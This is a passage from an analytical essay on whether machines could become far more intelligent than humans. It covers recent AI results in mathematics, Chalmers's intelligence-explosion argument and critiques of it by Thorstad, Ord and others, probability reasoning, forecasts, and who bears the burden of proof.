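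The newest claims are harder to assess. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. It had used the same model for a claim it made in September about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Many of the manuscripts include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and OpenAI warned that the results without such proofs could contain errors. A Lean proof guarantees only that the formal statement follows from the axioms, so a person still has to confirm that the statement means what the manuscript claims. Results without formal proofs should count as claims until specialists have checked them.

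The confirmed results show that machines can succeed where generations of mathematicians failed, but it is harder to tell how large the machines' lead is. AI companies announce their successes and seldom list all the problems their models attempted, so three famous conjectures settled in ten attempts would look the same to outsiders as three settled in ten thousand. The results also give little indication of how long a human would have needed. Javier Gómez-Serrano, a mathematician at Brown University, made a more direct comparison in 2025. Harris reported him as saying that AI was producing results in a day or two that would have taken a person months. If "months" means three months, a two-day result is about 45 times faster. That is a large advantage, but the limited version of the thought experiment requires a system to do 500 years of the whole profession's work in one year.

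Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in July 2026 and announced that he was joining OpenAI's safety team, is among the mathematicians who expect AI to become "robustly superhuman at what professional mathematicians currently do" very soon. He said so in Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*. The word "currently" leaves open whether AI would also change what the profession does.

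### Settling questions and founding fields

Humans posed both of the conjectures that machines disproved, but the system in the thought experiment has to pose its own. Critics see a large difference between resolving a conjecture someone else posed and posing a new one. According to Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet*, AI systems have larger working memories than people and know about more subjects, but have not developed conceptually new theories or structures. The article nevertheless expresses confidence that AI will eventually do so, and guesses that it will be sooner rather than later.

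The invention of groups is an example of what the critics mean. Around 1830, Évariste Galois worked out which polynomial equations have solutions that can be written with ordinary arithmetic and roots. He did this by studying the ways of rearranging an equation's solutions, and collections of such rearrangements became known as groups. Physicists and chemists now use groups to describe symmetry. A machine that had answered Galois's question by an enormous calculation would not have given anyone group theory.

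The mathematician David Bessis makes a similar point from his own career in *The fall of the theorem economy*. One of his best theorems has a proof only a few pages long. The preliminaries involve replacing the axioms of a dozen or so classical papers with slightly more general ones, which he calls a giant find-and-replace. He never wrote out the hundreds of pages this would have taken. The hard part was seeing what to state. Systems that excel at proving given statements could therefore miss much of what mathematicians do. Avigad (2026), in *What is mathematics now, and what should it be?*, also thinks that impressive theorem provers have obscured a broader view of what AI can do for mathematics, though he is optimistic.

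How far machines have already crossed this line depends on what counts as creative. In an interview with the research group Epoch AI, before the summer's results, Litt said that models had not really solved problems that required creativity. His *Library of Babel* essay of February 2026 lists theory-building among the obstacles to automating mathematics. Tao's view of the Jacobian counterexample suggests that finding it took something better than blind search, and Castelvecchi (2026), writing in *Nature* about Erdős problem #1196, mentions surprising connections models have made between fields. Litt's remark now looks too strong as a statement about creativity in general, but the narrower criticism about founding fields still holds, because a clever counterexample or an unexpected connection is not a new theory.

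A participant in the discussion of the unit-distance result compares a future model to a phantom textbook that already contains every proof, which someone could retrieve with the right prompt. Such a textbook would be very powerful, but humans would still choose the questions. The machine in the thought experiment would also have to choose the questions itself.

Barkeshli and colleagues include recreating all of mathematics, even the parts nobody pursued, in a list of ten criteria for a machine that discovers mathematics on its own. The machine has to propose new definitions as well as theorems, select a small number of its results as particularly interesting, and explain why it chose them. When it adds its discoveries to its knowledge base and starts again, it should keep finding more. A program that lists all theorems fails because it doesn't select any, as does a program that answers every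 question put to it but never proposes anything itself.

They also suggest how a machine could judge an idea without asking people. A good definition shortens many proofs, and the machine could calculate how much it saves. Suppose that explaining a new concept takes 20 pages, and that using it saves 3 pages in each of 100 proofs. The concept saves 280 pages overall. If it shortened only five proofs, it would save 15 pages, fewer than the explanation takes. The definition of a group would score very well on this measure. The measure may not match human taste, since people also value theorems for being surprising or useful.

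The people judging the results might not recognise the best ones, just as they might not recognise political advice better than their own. In *Human Mathematics in the Age of Reasoning Machines*, the mathematician Akshay Venkatesh expects mechanical reasoning to change what mathematics is as well as how people do it, and thinks mathematicians will have to renegotiate this among themselves and with society. If the standard of value shifts as the machines improve, nobody can use it to measure how far ahead they are. Litt fears a worse outcome, in which human expertise in mathematics is "totally lost" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). That would leave no competent judges and no way to observe what humans would have achieved alone.

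History offers a partial solution, because strange ideas can prove themselves on familiar problems. In the sixteenth century, Italian mathematicians had a formula for solving cubic equations. Applied to x³ = 15x + 4, it gives

x = ∛(2 + √−121) + ∛(2 − √−121),

which seems meaningless, since no ordinary number has a square of −121. Rafael Bombelli calculated with such roots anyway and found that the two parts come to 2 + √−1 and 2 − √−1. The strange terms cancel, leaving x = 4. Anyone who distrusted the method could still check that 4³ = 64 and that 15 × 4 + 4 = 64. A machine's untaken mathematics could earn trust in the same way, by settling questions that people had already asked and giving answers they can check.

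### A test with a cut-off date

Today's language models were trained on most of published mathematics, so asking them to invent calculus can't show whether they could have done it without having seen it. Researchers could test a version of the thought experiment by training a system only on texts from before a certain date and seeing how much of the later mathematics it finds. Barkeshli and colleagues' criteria allow for this, since a discovery only has to go beyond what the machine knew at the start.

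With a cut-off of 1900, the test might go like this.

1. Researchers collect texts written before 1900 and remove modern introductions, footnotes and translations.
2. They train a system on these texts alone and let it practise on problems it makes up itself.
3. They give it a fixed amount of computing power and one year, without suggesting any topics.
4. The system submits its 1,000 most important discoveries, with definitions, proofs and reasons for choosing them.
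5. Experts compare the list with the mathematics of the twentieth century and examine whatever doesn't match.

The limit of 1,000 prevents the system from passing by volume. There are 10¹⁷⁰ possible strings of just 100 symbols, so it would almost never find a deep modern theorem by luck. If many of its discoveries matched results that took humans decades to reach, either it would have something like a mathematician's judgement or later knowledge would have leaked into its training.

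Leaks of later knowledge are the main difficulty, since a single modern footnote could reveal an important idea. Researchers could look for leaks by asking the system about wars, inventions and elections after 1900, which it should know nothing about. Their own questions could also give the answer away. For example, asking a system trained only on texts up to 1820 about the rearrangements of an equation's solutions would give it half of Galois's discovery. If researchers have to suggest topics, they should mix ones that proved fruitful with ones that led nowhere. A subtler problem is that the formal language Lean rests on a twentieth-century theory of logic, so a system that works in it starts with some later ideas.

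Discoveries that match nothing in the literature would be candidates for mathematics nobody pursued. Most might be true but dull, and the experts might undervalue some of the rest. The clearest successes would be ideas that also solve a problem still open today, since no training text could have contained the solution. The models behind the 2026 disproofs couldn't have recalled the answers either, because nobody had published them, but they could have assembled them from techniques in papers in their training data. A system trained only on text up to 1900 wouldn't have had those papers.

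If the system recovered most of the important mathematics of 1900 to 1950, it would have done fifty years of humanity's mathematical work in one year, which is a wide margin. If it also produced new theories that settled open problems, it would have passed a reduced version of the whole thought experiment. Failure would be harder to interpret, because so little text survives from before 1900 that the system might have had too little to learn from. Researchers could investigate this by moving the cut-off to 1950 and then to 2000. If the system kept failing as the amount of text grew, a shortage of text would become a less convincing explanation.

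## How does an argument get from possible to likely?

In 2015, a reader commenting on the AI Impacts blog granted that greatly superhuman intelligence is physically possible. The reader thought some collection of algorithms would recognise patterns far better than people do, in every context where people recognise them, but added that this has no immediate implications for whether superhuman AI will arrive suddenly.

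The comment was a response to *Making or breaking a thinking machine* (Grace, 2015), which criticised a common argument that because the slowest and the cleverest people have nearly identical brains, the human range must be a narrow band that AI will cross almost overnight. Grace compared people to a yard full of rocket cars of the same design, some of which barely move because their fuel tanks are broken. Mending a tank takes an afternoon because the hard work of design is already done. AI developers are more like an inventor whose first home-made car has just reached two miles per hour, who has no finished design to work from and might need two centuries. Grace replied to the commenter that she also thought AI far beyond human abilities was likely, but couldn't see how the similarity of human brains supported this.

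Anyone who wants to get from "physically possible" to "likely" has to add at least four things:

- a method that leads from today's machines to the one in question;
- enough energy, chips, data and money to carry it out;
- people or machines that want to carry it out for as long as it takes;
- the absence of any defeater, such as a war or an enforced ban.

They also have to name a period, since a method that would take ten thousand years makes nothing likely this century.

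### From AI to AI++

The best-known attempt to supply these premises is the argument that Chalmers published in 2010.

1. Within centuries, some machine will match an average human (AI).
2. Once AI exists, a machine that surpasses the best human (AI+) will follow within decades.
3. Once AI+ exists, a machine as far above the best human as that human is above a mouse (AI++) will follow within decades.

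The conclusion is that AI++ will arrive within a few centuries. Chalmers attaches the words "absent defeaters" to the conclusion and to every premise.

Chalmers gives two arguments for the step to AI. He argues that the brain is a machine that engineers will eventually be able to emulate, which Landgrebe and Smith deny. He also argues that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom found a gap in the argument from evolution. If intelligence evolved on only one planet in a trillion, everyone who wondered about it would live on such a planet, so our own existence is poor evidence that intelligence evolves easily. In a later reply to 26 commentaries, Chalmers accepted that such worries make the argument from evolution secondary. Another critic thought the brain too complex to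 emulate, and Chalmers answered that he had allowed centuries for the work. He guessed that people would simulate individual cells well by 2100, and added a century for the rest of the brain's structure and another for its body and surroundings.

The step from AI to AI+ depends on what Chalmers calls an *extendible method*, one that people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Sexual reproduction creates human-level minds but isn't extendible, because people can't easily improve it to have more intelligent children. Brain emulation isn't clearly extendible either, since a more accurate emulation only matches the original brain more closely. Machine learning probably is, because engineers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer. One objection is that human intelligence happens to be at the limit of what is possible, or at a point that can't easily be exceeded.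 Chalmers finds this implausible but admits he can't exclude it.

Most of the controversy concerns the step from AI+ to AI++. Chalmers assumes that a more intelligent designer can build a proportionately more intelligent machine, which he calls the *proportionality thesis*. If every machine builds a successor at least r times as intelligent as itself, then after n generations

intelligence ≥ rⁿ × (intelligence of the first designer).

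If each generation improves on the last by 10% (r = 1.1), a hundredfold increase takes 49 generations. But if each gain were half the previous one, as in Walsh's example of diminishing returns, the machines would never improve by more than about 21% in total (1.1 × 1.05 × 1.025 × … ≈ 1.21).

The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that shrinking gains approach a limit. Chalmers replied that his argument excludes shrinking gains by definition, because a machine counts as the next in the series only if it improves on the last by some fixed minimum. The reply is correct, but it leaves open whether the next machine will ever exist. Chalmers acknowledged that his case may depend largely on the proportionality thesis, and was disappointed that none of the 26 commentaries focused on it.

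Thorstad later challenged Chalmers's evidence for the proportionality thesis. Chalmers relies mainly on a comparison between Alan Turing and an average person. The difference in their design ability was fairly small, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad points out that this is a single case from the earliest days of computing, before anyone had used up the easy discoveries. It can't show that the pattern would hold through dozens of generations of AI systems. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing and still much worse at designing computers, so greater intelligence doesn't always bring greater design ability. Both objections are good. They don't refute the proportionality thesis, but they leave it with very little support.

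A teacher in one of Chalmers's audiences suggested a parody of his argument. In it, a superteacher is someone we teach to surpass every existing teacher. Since training teachers is a kind of teaching, superteachers could train even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Nobody expects one, presumably because a pupil's brain can absorb only so much, however good the lesson is. A defender of Chalmers has to explain why machine design has no similar limit, or a much higher one. The obvious answer is that designers can give a machine a larger or different "brain", which teachers can't do for their pupils.

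Chalmers also has a fallback argument that doesn't need the proportionality thesis. Even if no algorithm could be much better than ours, speed and numbers might be enough. He imagines a being that achieves in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project achieved in five years, and judges it at least as far beyond us as we are beyond dogs. Five years is about 158 million seconds, so the being would be equivalent to hundreds of minds, each running about 158 million times faster than a human. By Cannell's figures for artificial brains, each mind would draw about 1.6 gigawatts, more than a large nuclear reactor produces. Physics permits this, but the power supply is a serious obstacle to calling it likely.

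Finally, a rapid increase in one ability may not bring others with it. Machines might get better at programming, and so at building machines that program, without getting better at medicine or diplomacy. Chalmers considers it an open question how strongly these abilities are correlated. He thinks it helps the argument that an expert programmer doesn't need to be good at medicine itself, only at building systems that are.

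### The likelihood of a defeater

Chalmers defines defeaters narrowly, as things that keep people or machines from using an ability they have to create intelligent systems. If he had counted everything that could prevent superintelligence as a defeater, his conclusion would have been that superintelligence will come unless something prevents it, which nobody could dispute. He sorts defeaters into situational ones, such as a shortage of energy, and motivational ones, such as a ban.

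The conclusion is therefore conditional and does not yet establish how probable superintelligence is. Prinz (2013) pointed out in his commentary that the likelihood of AI++ depends on the likelihood of defeaters. Someone who is 90% sure of Chalmers's premises but sees only a 40% chance of avoiding every defeater should get a probability of just 36% from his argument alone (0.9 × 0.4), if the two judgements are independent.

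Chalmers considers motivational defeaters the most likely kind. When he discussed them with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, they agreed that the United States would probably not block such research, because a foreign power might then succeed first. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) reports that the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge thought this kind of competition was one of three mechanisms that would lead to superhuman machines. Competition makes a lasting ban harder, but rivals have limited weapons by treaty before, so a ban is still possible.

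A project can also fail because nobody wants the result enough. Pinker gives the example of a nuclear-powered vacuum cleaner, which he considers possible but never worth building. He asked Aaronson why anyone would duplicate an entire human when it is hard enough to build a tool that does one thing well. Driving has a simple goal and only three things to control, and many companies had invested heavily in automating it. Yet in 2022 Pinker thought machines were still years, if not decades, from surpassing human drivers. A machine that did everything would have to overcome a similar difficulty for every task.

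Aaronson answered that much of this comes down to timescale. A sceptic in the nineteenth century could have warned that each thing we now do with computers would be extremely hard to automate. That would have been sound advice for engineers starting a century of work, but a bad argument that the work could never succeed. The reply is persuasive about what could happen eventually, but it doesn't support the claim that superintelligence is likely by 2050, because the nineteenth-century sceptic would have been right about the following fifty years.

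The nuclear-powered vacuum cleaner never had a market because a wall socket provides power more cheaply and safely. Superintelligence might likewise lose out to a collection of specialised programs that did most of what people wanted at a fraction of the price. But customers aren't the only source of demand. Ord (2026) writes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that leading AI companies increasingly talk about using AI to design and build its own successors. So the motive Pinker couldn't find in 2022 exists, although it might not last through decades of expensive work or a serious accident. Similarly, Aaronson expected regulation and fear to delay self-driving cars even after they became safer than human drivers, because a death caused by a machine's strange mistake is more frightening than an ordinary crash.

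### Diminishing returns

A method might also work but deliver smaller and smaller gains. Contributors to an online forum have debated whether returns to intelligence diminish just above the human level. One argued that intelligence made humans dominant, so evolution would have kept increasing it until further increases were hardly worth having. Others replied that a larger brain uses more of its owner's energy while the whole group shares the benefits, so evolution may have stopped well before that point. Evolution has also had little time, since by one estimate humans have had language for only 50,000 to 150,000 years.

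Whether returns to intelligence diminish or grow can depend on what you measure, even for the same machine. If a predictor starts at 50% accuracy and repeatedly halves its errors, its accuracy rises to 75%, 87.5% and then 93.75%, so each improvement adds half as much as the last. But suppose a plan fails if any step in it is wrong, and you want at least a 90% chance of success. A planner who gets each step right 99% of the time can manage 10 steps (0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90). One who gets 99.9% right can manage 105, so an improvement of less than one percentage point allows plans about ten times longer.

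Thorstad's evidence is about research rather than evolution. He grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, but disputes that their intelligence would then grow explosively. He asks for extraordinary evidence for that claim and gives four reasons to expect slower growth.

1. *Good ideas become harder to find.* In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research (adjusted for inflation) yielded more than forty new drugs approved in the United States. By the 2000s, it yielded less than one.
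2. *A single bottleneck can hold up everything else*, just as waiting for experiments would hold up a sped-up Einstein.
3. *Physical constraints tighten.* The transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and new chip factories cost billions of dollars.
4. *Performance rises more slowly than computing power.* In chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction, exponential growth in computing power has brought roughly linear gains.

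To illustrate the fourth reason, Thorstad notes that the number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, and that few people would say computers had become 33 million times more intelligent. This resembles the earlier argument that intelligence grows as the logarithm of computation, and it has the same weakness, since whether growth is linear depends on the scale used to measure intelligence. For example, a steady rise in Elo points multiplies the odds of winning by the same factor each year.

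Harder ideas don't by themselves rule out explosive growth, because the number of researchers can grow too. Ord explains this with a standard model from economics:

rate of improvement = c × L^λ × A^(1−β).

A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and c is a constant. The exponent λ is at most 1 and allows for researchers duplicating one another's work. The number β is positive and measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. With a fixed number of human researchers, progress is slower than exponential. But suppose that AI does the research and that A measures how efficiently it uses computing power. Doubling A then doubles the number of AI researchers that the same chips can run, so L grows in proportion to A. For a fixed stock of chips,

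rate of improvement = (a constant) × A^(1+λ−β).

If λ is larger than β, the exponent exceeds 1 and growth is faster than exponential, even though each idea is harder to find than the last. With β = 0.5, for example, λ = 0.7 gives an exponent of 1.2 and an explosion, while λ = 0.4 gives 0.9 and no explosion. Ord cautions that this models an explosion in the amount of AI labour, not in its intelligence. Such an explosion would produce more and more researchers of human ability, so it would lead more directly to a collective superintelligence than to a quality one.

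Ord also finds that people who build such models have neglected the *generation time*, which is how long one round of improvement takes. In a scenario that Yudkowsky described in 1996, machines take two years to double their own speed, then one year, then six months, and so on, so that infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Ord shows that growth can approach infinity in a finite time only if the generation time shrinks towards zero. Suppose a round can never take less than six months, perhaps because factories need that long to make new chips. After four years the machines would be only 16 times faster than at the start. They would keep doubling every six months, and after another three years they would be over a thousand times faster than at the start. A bottleneck like this would rule out the most extreme scenarios but still permit very rapid change.

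The four reasons therefore count against a sudden rise to superintelligence much more than against a slow one. Thorstad says they don't make an intelligence explosion physically impossible. He calculates that a quantity growing by 2% a year takes almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold, which is far too slow for an explosion. But growth at that rate would fit within the "centuries" Chalmers allowed, if anything could sustain it for that long.

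### Evidence from being human

Pereira treats your present experience as a random draw, so your being human is evidence against a future full of superintelligent machines. He accepts that this also lowers the odds of human-level AI, just as learning that a road is under 100 miles long makes it less likely to be over 10 miles.

He has to assume not only that the machines would be conscious, but also that they would be numerous or long-lasting enough to dominate all experience. A few superintelligences living alongside billions of people might not dominate it. He also has to give larger minds more weight in the draw, because animals vastly outnumber people and an unweighted draw would make being human very unlikely even without superintelligences. He admits that it is an open question whether human minds are large enough to outweigh all those animals.

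The argument is even more vulnerable to a rival rule about how to reason from your own existence. Let H be the amount of human experience there ever is, and T the total amount of experience of every kind. On Pereira's rule, the chance of finding yourself human is H/T. If machines make T a million times larger, that chance becomes a million times smaller, which seems to be strong evidence against such machines. But according to the *self-indication assumption*, you should also favour possible worlds in proportion to how many observers they contain. Chalmers is fairly sympathetic to this assumption, which he discusses in connection with how easily intelligence evolves. If it applies to amounts of experience too, the world with the machines starts with a million times more weight, and the two effects cancel:

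T × (H/T) = H.

Being human would then be no evidence either way. Philosophers still disagree about which rule is right, so it would be unwise to let Pereira's argument greatly change an estimate based on engineering and politics.

### Adding up the chances

Once people put numbers on the premises, the structure of an argument can matter as much as the numbers. Suppose that superintelligence requires five things to go right and that each has an 80% chance. If they are independent, the chance of all five is

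0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33.

Five steps that each look likely add up to a conclusion that is probably false. But now suppose that there are three separate routes to superintelligence, such as machine learning, brain emulation and artificial evolution, and that each has only a 30% chance of working. If they are independent, the chance that at least one works is

1 − 0.7³ ≈ 0.66.

A conclusion can be probably true even if each of three routes to it looks unlikely, because only one has to work. Sceptics and believers can therefore reach different estimates by choosing whether to list requirements, which lower the probability, or routes, which raise it.

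Independence usually fails because the same facts affect several steps or routes at once. For instance, nobody knows whether intelligence will turn out to be easy or hard to engineer. Suppose the two possibilities are equally likely, and each of the five steps has a 96% chance of success if intelligence is easy to engineer and 64% if it is hard, which still averages 80%. Suppose also that each of the three routes has a 55% chance if it is easy and 5% if it is hard, which still averages 30%.

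| | If independent | With the shared uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| All five steps succeed | 33% | 46% |
| At least one of three routes succeeds | 66% | 53% |

Shared uncertainty makes a long chain of steps more likely to hold than if the steps were independent, but it also makes several routes more likely to fail together. The three routes also all need chips, money and permission, so a worldwide ban or a collapse in chip production could end all of them.

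You can multiply the probabilities of the steps without assuming independence if you estimate each one *given that all the earlier steps have succeeded*. The multiplication is then exact. Someone who thinks there is an 80% chance of sustained funding in general might put it at 95% in a world where machines had already surpassed the best humans. People easily forget to raise their estimates in this way, and each omission makes the final figure too low. They can also lower it by accident if they split one 80% step into two and give each half 80%, which turns 0.8 into 0.64.

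### What forecasters and experiments indicate

Most forecasts are about when machines will match or surpass humans, and very few are about how far beyond humans they will go. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues describe an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. From 774 responses to a question about when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers, AI Impacts calculated a 50% chance of this by 2116. The same method had given 2164 a year earlier, and a forecast that moves 48 years in one year doesn't deserve much confidence. A machine that was only 1% better than every worker would also satisfy the definition, so the forecast doesn't address the "way beyond" claim.

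The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* reports on a panel of experts who answer questions about AI over several years. On average, they expected 23% of the panel to say that the AI of 2030 most closely matched a "rapid" scenario. The institute revised its wording after a critic pointed out that this isn't a 23% chance of rapid progress. An expert could answer 23% because they are certain that about 23% of the panel will choose "rapid", or because they think there is a 23% chance that everyone will.

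Recent accuracy hasn't shown which forecasters to trust about the long run. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared people who expected human-level AI by 2030 with people who expected it later, and found that the two groups predicted 2025 progress about equally well. That isn't surprising, because people can agree about next year's test scores while disagreeing about whether high scores will lead to machines that transform research.

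Direct evidence on whether AI speeds up AI research would be more useful, since the step from AI+ to AI++ depends on it. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (December 2025) argued that no AI system had ever shown sustained, open-ended self-improvement without human help, and that the errors of new models were still falling along the usual curve, with no sign of acceleration. Ord lists examples of partial automation, including AI that found faster ways to multiply matrices and AI that helps write the code for new AI systems. The share of work automated has since become large at Anthropic, which reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that its model Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged in May. In September 2026, Anthropic said that Claude was leading 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February.

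The company produced these figures itself, using its own models to rate who was leading the work, and people still supervised that work. The figures also measure how much of the work AI does, not how much faster research goes. If writing code took 30% of a project's time and AI reduced that to zero, the project would be finished only about 1.4 times faster (1/0.7). The 2026 figures make it much harder to dismiss self-improvement as purely theoretical, but nobody has yet observed a series of machines in which each designs a better successor on its own.

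### Why a trend doesn't reveal its ceiling

People have often extended a rising curve too far. Fisher and Severini describe how the historian Henry Adams started from the doubling of coal production and predicted in 1909 that the progress of thought would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. Thorstad mentions a model from 1960 in which the world's population became infinite in 2026. Population growth had been accelerating, but demographers now expect the population to level off at around 11 billion.

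The inventor Ray Kurzweil accepts that every technology levels off, but argues that a new one always takes over, so progress as a whole keeps accelerating. This has happened several times in computing, and his argument is a fair reply to anyone who expects AI progress to stop when one method levels off. But past replacements don't guarantee that another method will be available each time. Bostrom was more careful: in Fisher and Severini's account, he considered a radical transformation of humanity likely if current trends continue and superintelligence proves feasible, and he didn't think anyone could guarantee either condition.

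Ord uses a simple equation to show how a curve can hide its limit. If A is a system's ability, K is the ceiling and k is a constant, then

rate of improvement = kA × (1 − A/K).

While A is small compared with K, the part in brackets is close to 1 and growth looks exponential. Growth later slows, and A never passes K. Suppose that human ability is 10 on some scale and the ceiling is either 100 or 10,000. The table gives the percentage growth rate as a share of its original value.

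| Ability | If the ceiling is 100 | If the ceiling is 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 99.99% |
| 10 (human level) | 90% | 99.9% |
| 50 | 50% | 99.5% |

When the machines reach the human level, their growth rates differ by only about a tenth, too little for today's tests to detect reliably. Yet one machine will end up at most ten times above us and the other up to a thousand times. A ceiling barely above us would be easier to notice. If the ceiling were 12, growth would already have fallen to a sixth of its original rate when the machine reached the human level. Steady growth up to that level would therefore be some evidence against a ceiling just above it.

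That inference assumes progress slows gradually, as in this equation. Progress might stop more abruptly if the source of improvement ran out. Chess programs passed the best humans without a pause, because the result of each game shows which moves worked, whoever is playing. A system that learns mainly by imitating human experts can improve quickly until it catches up with them, and then slow down, even if far better performance is possible.

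## Who has to prove what?

A trend can't show where it will level off, so neither side can settle the dispute with a graph. People often respond that their opponents have the *burden of proof*, which is what someone who asserts or denies a claim has to show before others should accept it. The philosopher Heck (2013), who despises such arguments, summed them up as "The other guy has the burden of proof" and knew of no reasonable way to decide who ought to have it.

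In a criminal trial, the law puts the burden of proof on the prosecution. Ordinary debates have no such rule, and according to CNRS's *Burden of Proof*, an entry in a dictionary of argumentation, people in them also argue about who has the burden.

Pigliucci and Boudry (2013), in *Prove it! The Burden of Proof Game in Science vs. Pseudoscience Disputes*, reject the common rule that the burden of proof falls on whoever makes the positive claim, because anyone can reword a positive claim as a negative one. For example, "Some possible mind is far beyond ours" means the same as "It is not true that every possible mind falls short of that." Historians who say that the Nazis used Zyklon B gas in concentration camps are making a positive claim, but the evidence is so strong that the burden now falls on anyone who denies it.

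Pigliucci and Boudry would instead place the burden on whoever contradicts what the relevant experts agree on. That rule assigns the burden for alien spacecraft, because most astronomers think visits to Earth are exceedingly improbable, but not for superintelligence, because the experts disagree. Of the 26 commentaries on his argument, Chalmers counted about fifteen that endorsed a singularity or at least discussed it sympathetically, and about ten that were sceptical. Fisher and Severini think such disagreements have more to do with people's views of how technology changes over time than with technical facts, so consulting more engineers might not produce a consensus.

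Dare and Kingsbury (2008) argue in *Putting the Burden of Proof in Its Place* that when people are trying to find the truth, everyone who makes a claim normally owes reasons for it. Courts and debating contests are different because they have other aims, such as protecting the accused or rewarding skill. Treating one view as the default can delay discoveries. In 1983, two Australian doctors began reporting evidence that linked ulcers to a bacterium, but most specialists kept blaming excess acid. The US National Institutes of Health did not recommend antibiotics as the standard treatment until 1994.

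An established theory can seem to need less support than a new one only because its defenders can point to evidence that others have already gathered. Neither the claim that intelligence far beyond the human level is possible nor its denial has such evidence behind it, so neither should be accepted by default.

### One example against every possible system

Both sides owe reasons, but not of the same kind. Let x stand for any physically possible system, and let F(x) mean that x is far beyond the best humans at virtually every intellectual task. A supporter of the "way beyond" claim says

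∃x F(x), or "F is true of at least one x",

and someone who denies it says

∀x ¬F(x), or "F is false of every x".

A single example would prove that intelligence far beyond the human level is possible. To prove that it is impossible, an argument has to cover every possible system, including designs nobody has thought of. Similarly, the Jacobian conjecture was a claim about every map of a certain kind, so one counterexample was enough to disprove it.

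Needing only one example helps the supporter less than it seems to, because nobody has one to show. The supporter still has to argue that one could exist. Someone who denies the claim doesn't have to examine systems one at a time if a general principle rules them all out, just as Euclid proved that there is no largest prime without checking every number.

The asymmetry disappears when the claim is about likelihood, because any estimate of the chance that something will happen is also an estimate of the chance that it won't. Someone who gives superintelligence a 5% chance of appearing this century therefore needs reasons as much as an enthusiast who says 80%. Chalmers's premises and Thorstad's grounds for expecting slower growth are attempts to supply such reasons.

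| Claim | A supporter must show | A denier must show | Someone who suspends judgement must concede |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Machines exceed humans at some intellectual tasks | One task at which a machine beats the best humans | That no machine does this at any task | That chess has already settled the question |
| 2. A machine could exceed humans at virtually all of them | That one possible machine could have all these strengths at once | That every possible machine would fall short at a substantial share of tasks | That today's human advantages may not be permanent |
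| 3. It could do so by a very wide margin | That most tasks leave a lot of room above us and that some possible machine could use it | That no possible machine could have a wide lead at most tasks | That the ceiling may be far above us |
| 4. A real development process could produce it | A workable method and a credible estimate of what it would cost | That every method would fail or need more than people can obtain | That a new method might succeed where the known ones fail |
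| 5. Someone probably will produce it | A probability above 50% for a stated period, with reasons that cover motives and defeaters | A probability below 50% for the same period, with reasons | That the chance may be too high to ignore |

People who suspend judgement have nothing to prove, but they can't then argue as if the claim were false. *Do extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence?*, by figsinwintertime, quotes the sociologist Marcello Truzzi making this distinction in 1987. Truzzi wrote that a true sceptic considers a claim "not proved rather than disproved". A critic who says there is evidence against the claim is also making a claim and has to support it.

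### Three sceptical arguments

In *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?* (2025), the computer scientist Newport complained that Yudkowsky had spent an interview on the dangers of superintelligent machines without explaining how anyone would build them. Newport compared this to giving a talk at a bioethics conference about fences for a cloned Tyrannosaurus, where the audience would demand to know why the speaker thought anyone was close to cloning one.

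Newport can fairly demand a mechanism from anyone who asserts the fourth or fifth claim. He is also right that "a slightly smarter machine will build an even smarter one" doesn't meet this demand unless someone explains how to make the first machine good enough. But the demand doesn't affect the third claim, as his own example shows. Tyrannosaurs once lived, so they are physically possible, even if nobody can ever bring one back.

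The comparison is also unfair in that we know of a specific obstacle to cloning a Tyrannosaurus, while nobody has identified a comparable obstacle to superintelligence. The oldest DNA anyone has recovered is about two million years old, and the last Tyrannosaurus died about 66 million years ago. Newport's main evidence was that AI systems struggled to write advanced programs, which looks dated given Anthropic's 2026 figures on how much of its code Claude writes.

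One commenter on Newport's post was a safety researcher who also doubts that language models will lead to superintelligence. The researcher asked Newport whether he believed that superintelligence is impossible, that it is almost certainly more than twenty years away, or that it might arrive sooner but isn't worth discussing. Each position would need a different defence. The researcher put the chance of superintelligence within twenty years at about 50%. Another commenter objected that such estimates seem to be based mainly on "vibes", and recalled that people in the 2010s expected self-driving cars to take off by the 2020s.

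The objection is reasonable, because not knowing whether a claim is true isn't enough reason to give it a 50% chance. If it were, you would also have to give superintelligence a 50% chance of arriving within a week.

Winikoff (2017), then a professor of information science at the University of Otago, argued in an opinion piece that we don't know whether superintelligence is possible, because humans prove that human-level intelligence is possible but nothing proves that a higher level is. He thought that limits on computation, such as the speed of light and unsolvable problems, suggest that intelligence may have limits too. He compared this to a skydiver, who stops accelerating at terminal velocity because of air resistance.

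This argument concerns the second and third claims, and Winikoff is entitled to suspend judgement about them. But his analogy gives no reason to think the limit is low. A skydiver falling belly-down levels off at about 200 kilometres per hour, but in 2012 Felix Baumgartner jumped from a height of 39 kilometres, where the air is very thin, and fell faster than sound. Winikoff also says that experts generally doubt that superintelligence is possible. He cites a survey in which AI researchers considered explosive progress after human-level AI "possible but improbable", but that is evidence about how fast machines will improve rather than how good they could become.

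The AI researcher Selmer Bringsjord, another of Chalmers's commentators, argued that belief in the singularity is logically brittle. According to Chalmers's reply, Bringsjord's argument sorts systems by what they can compute. He places ordinary AI at the level of a Turing machine and argues that a system at that level could never create one above it, so AI could never lead to AI++. He also thinks humans are above that level, in which case AI could never even match us.

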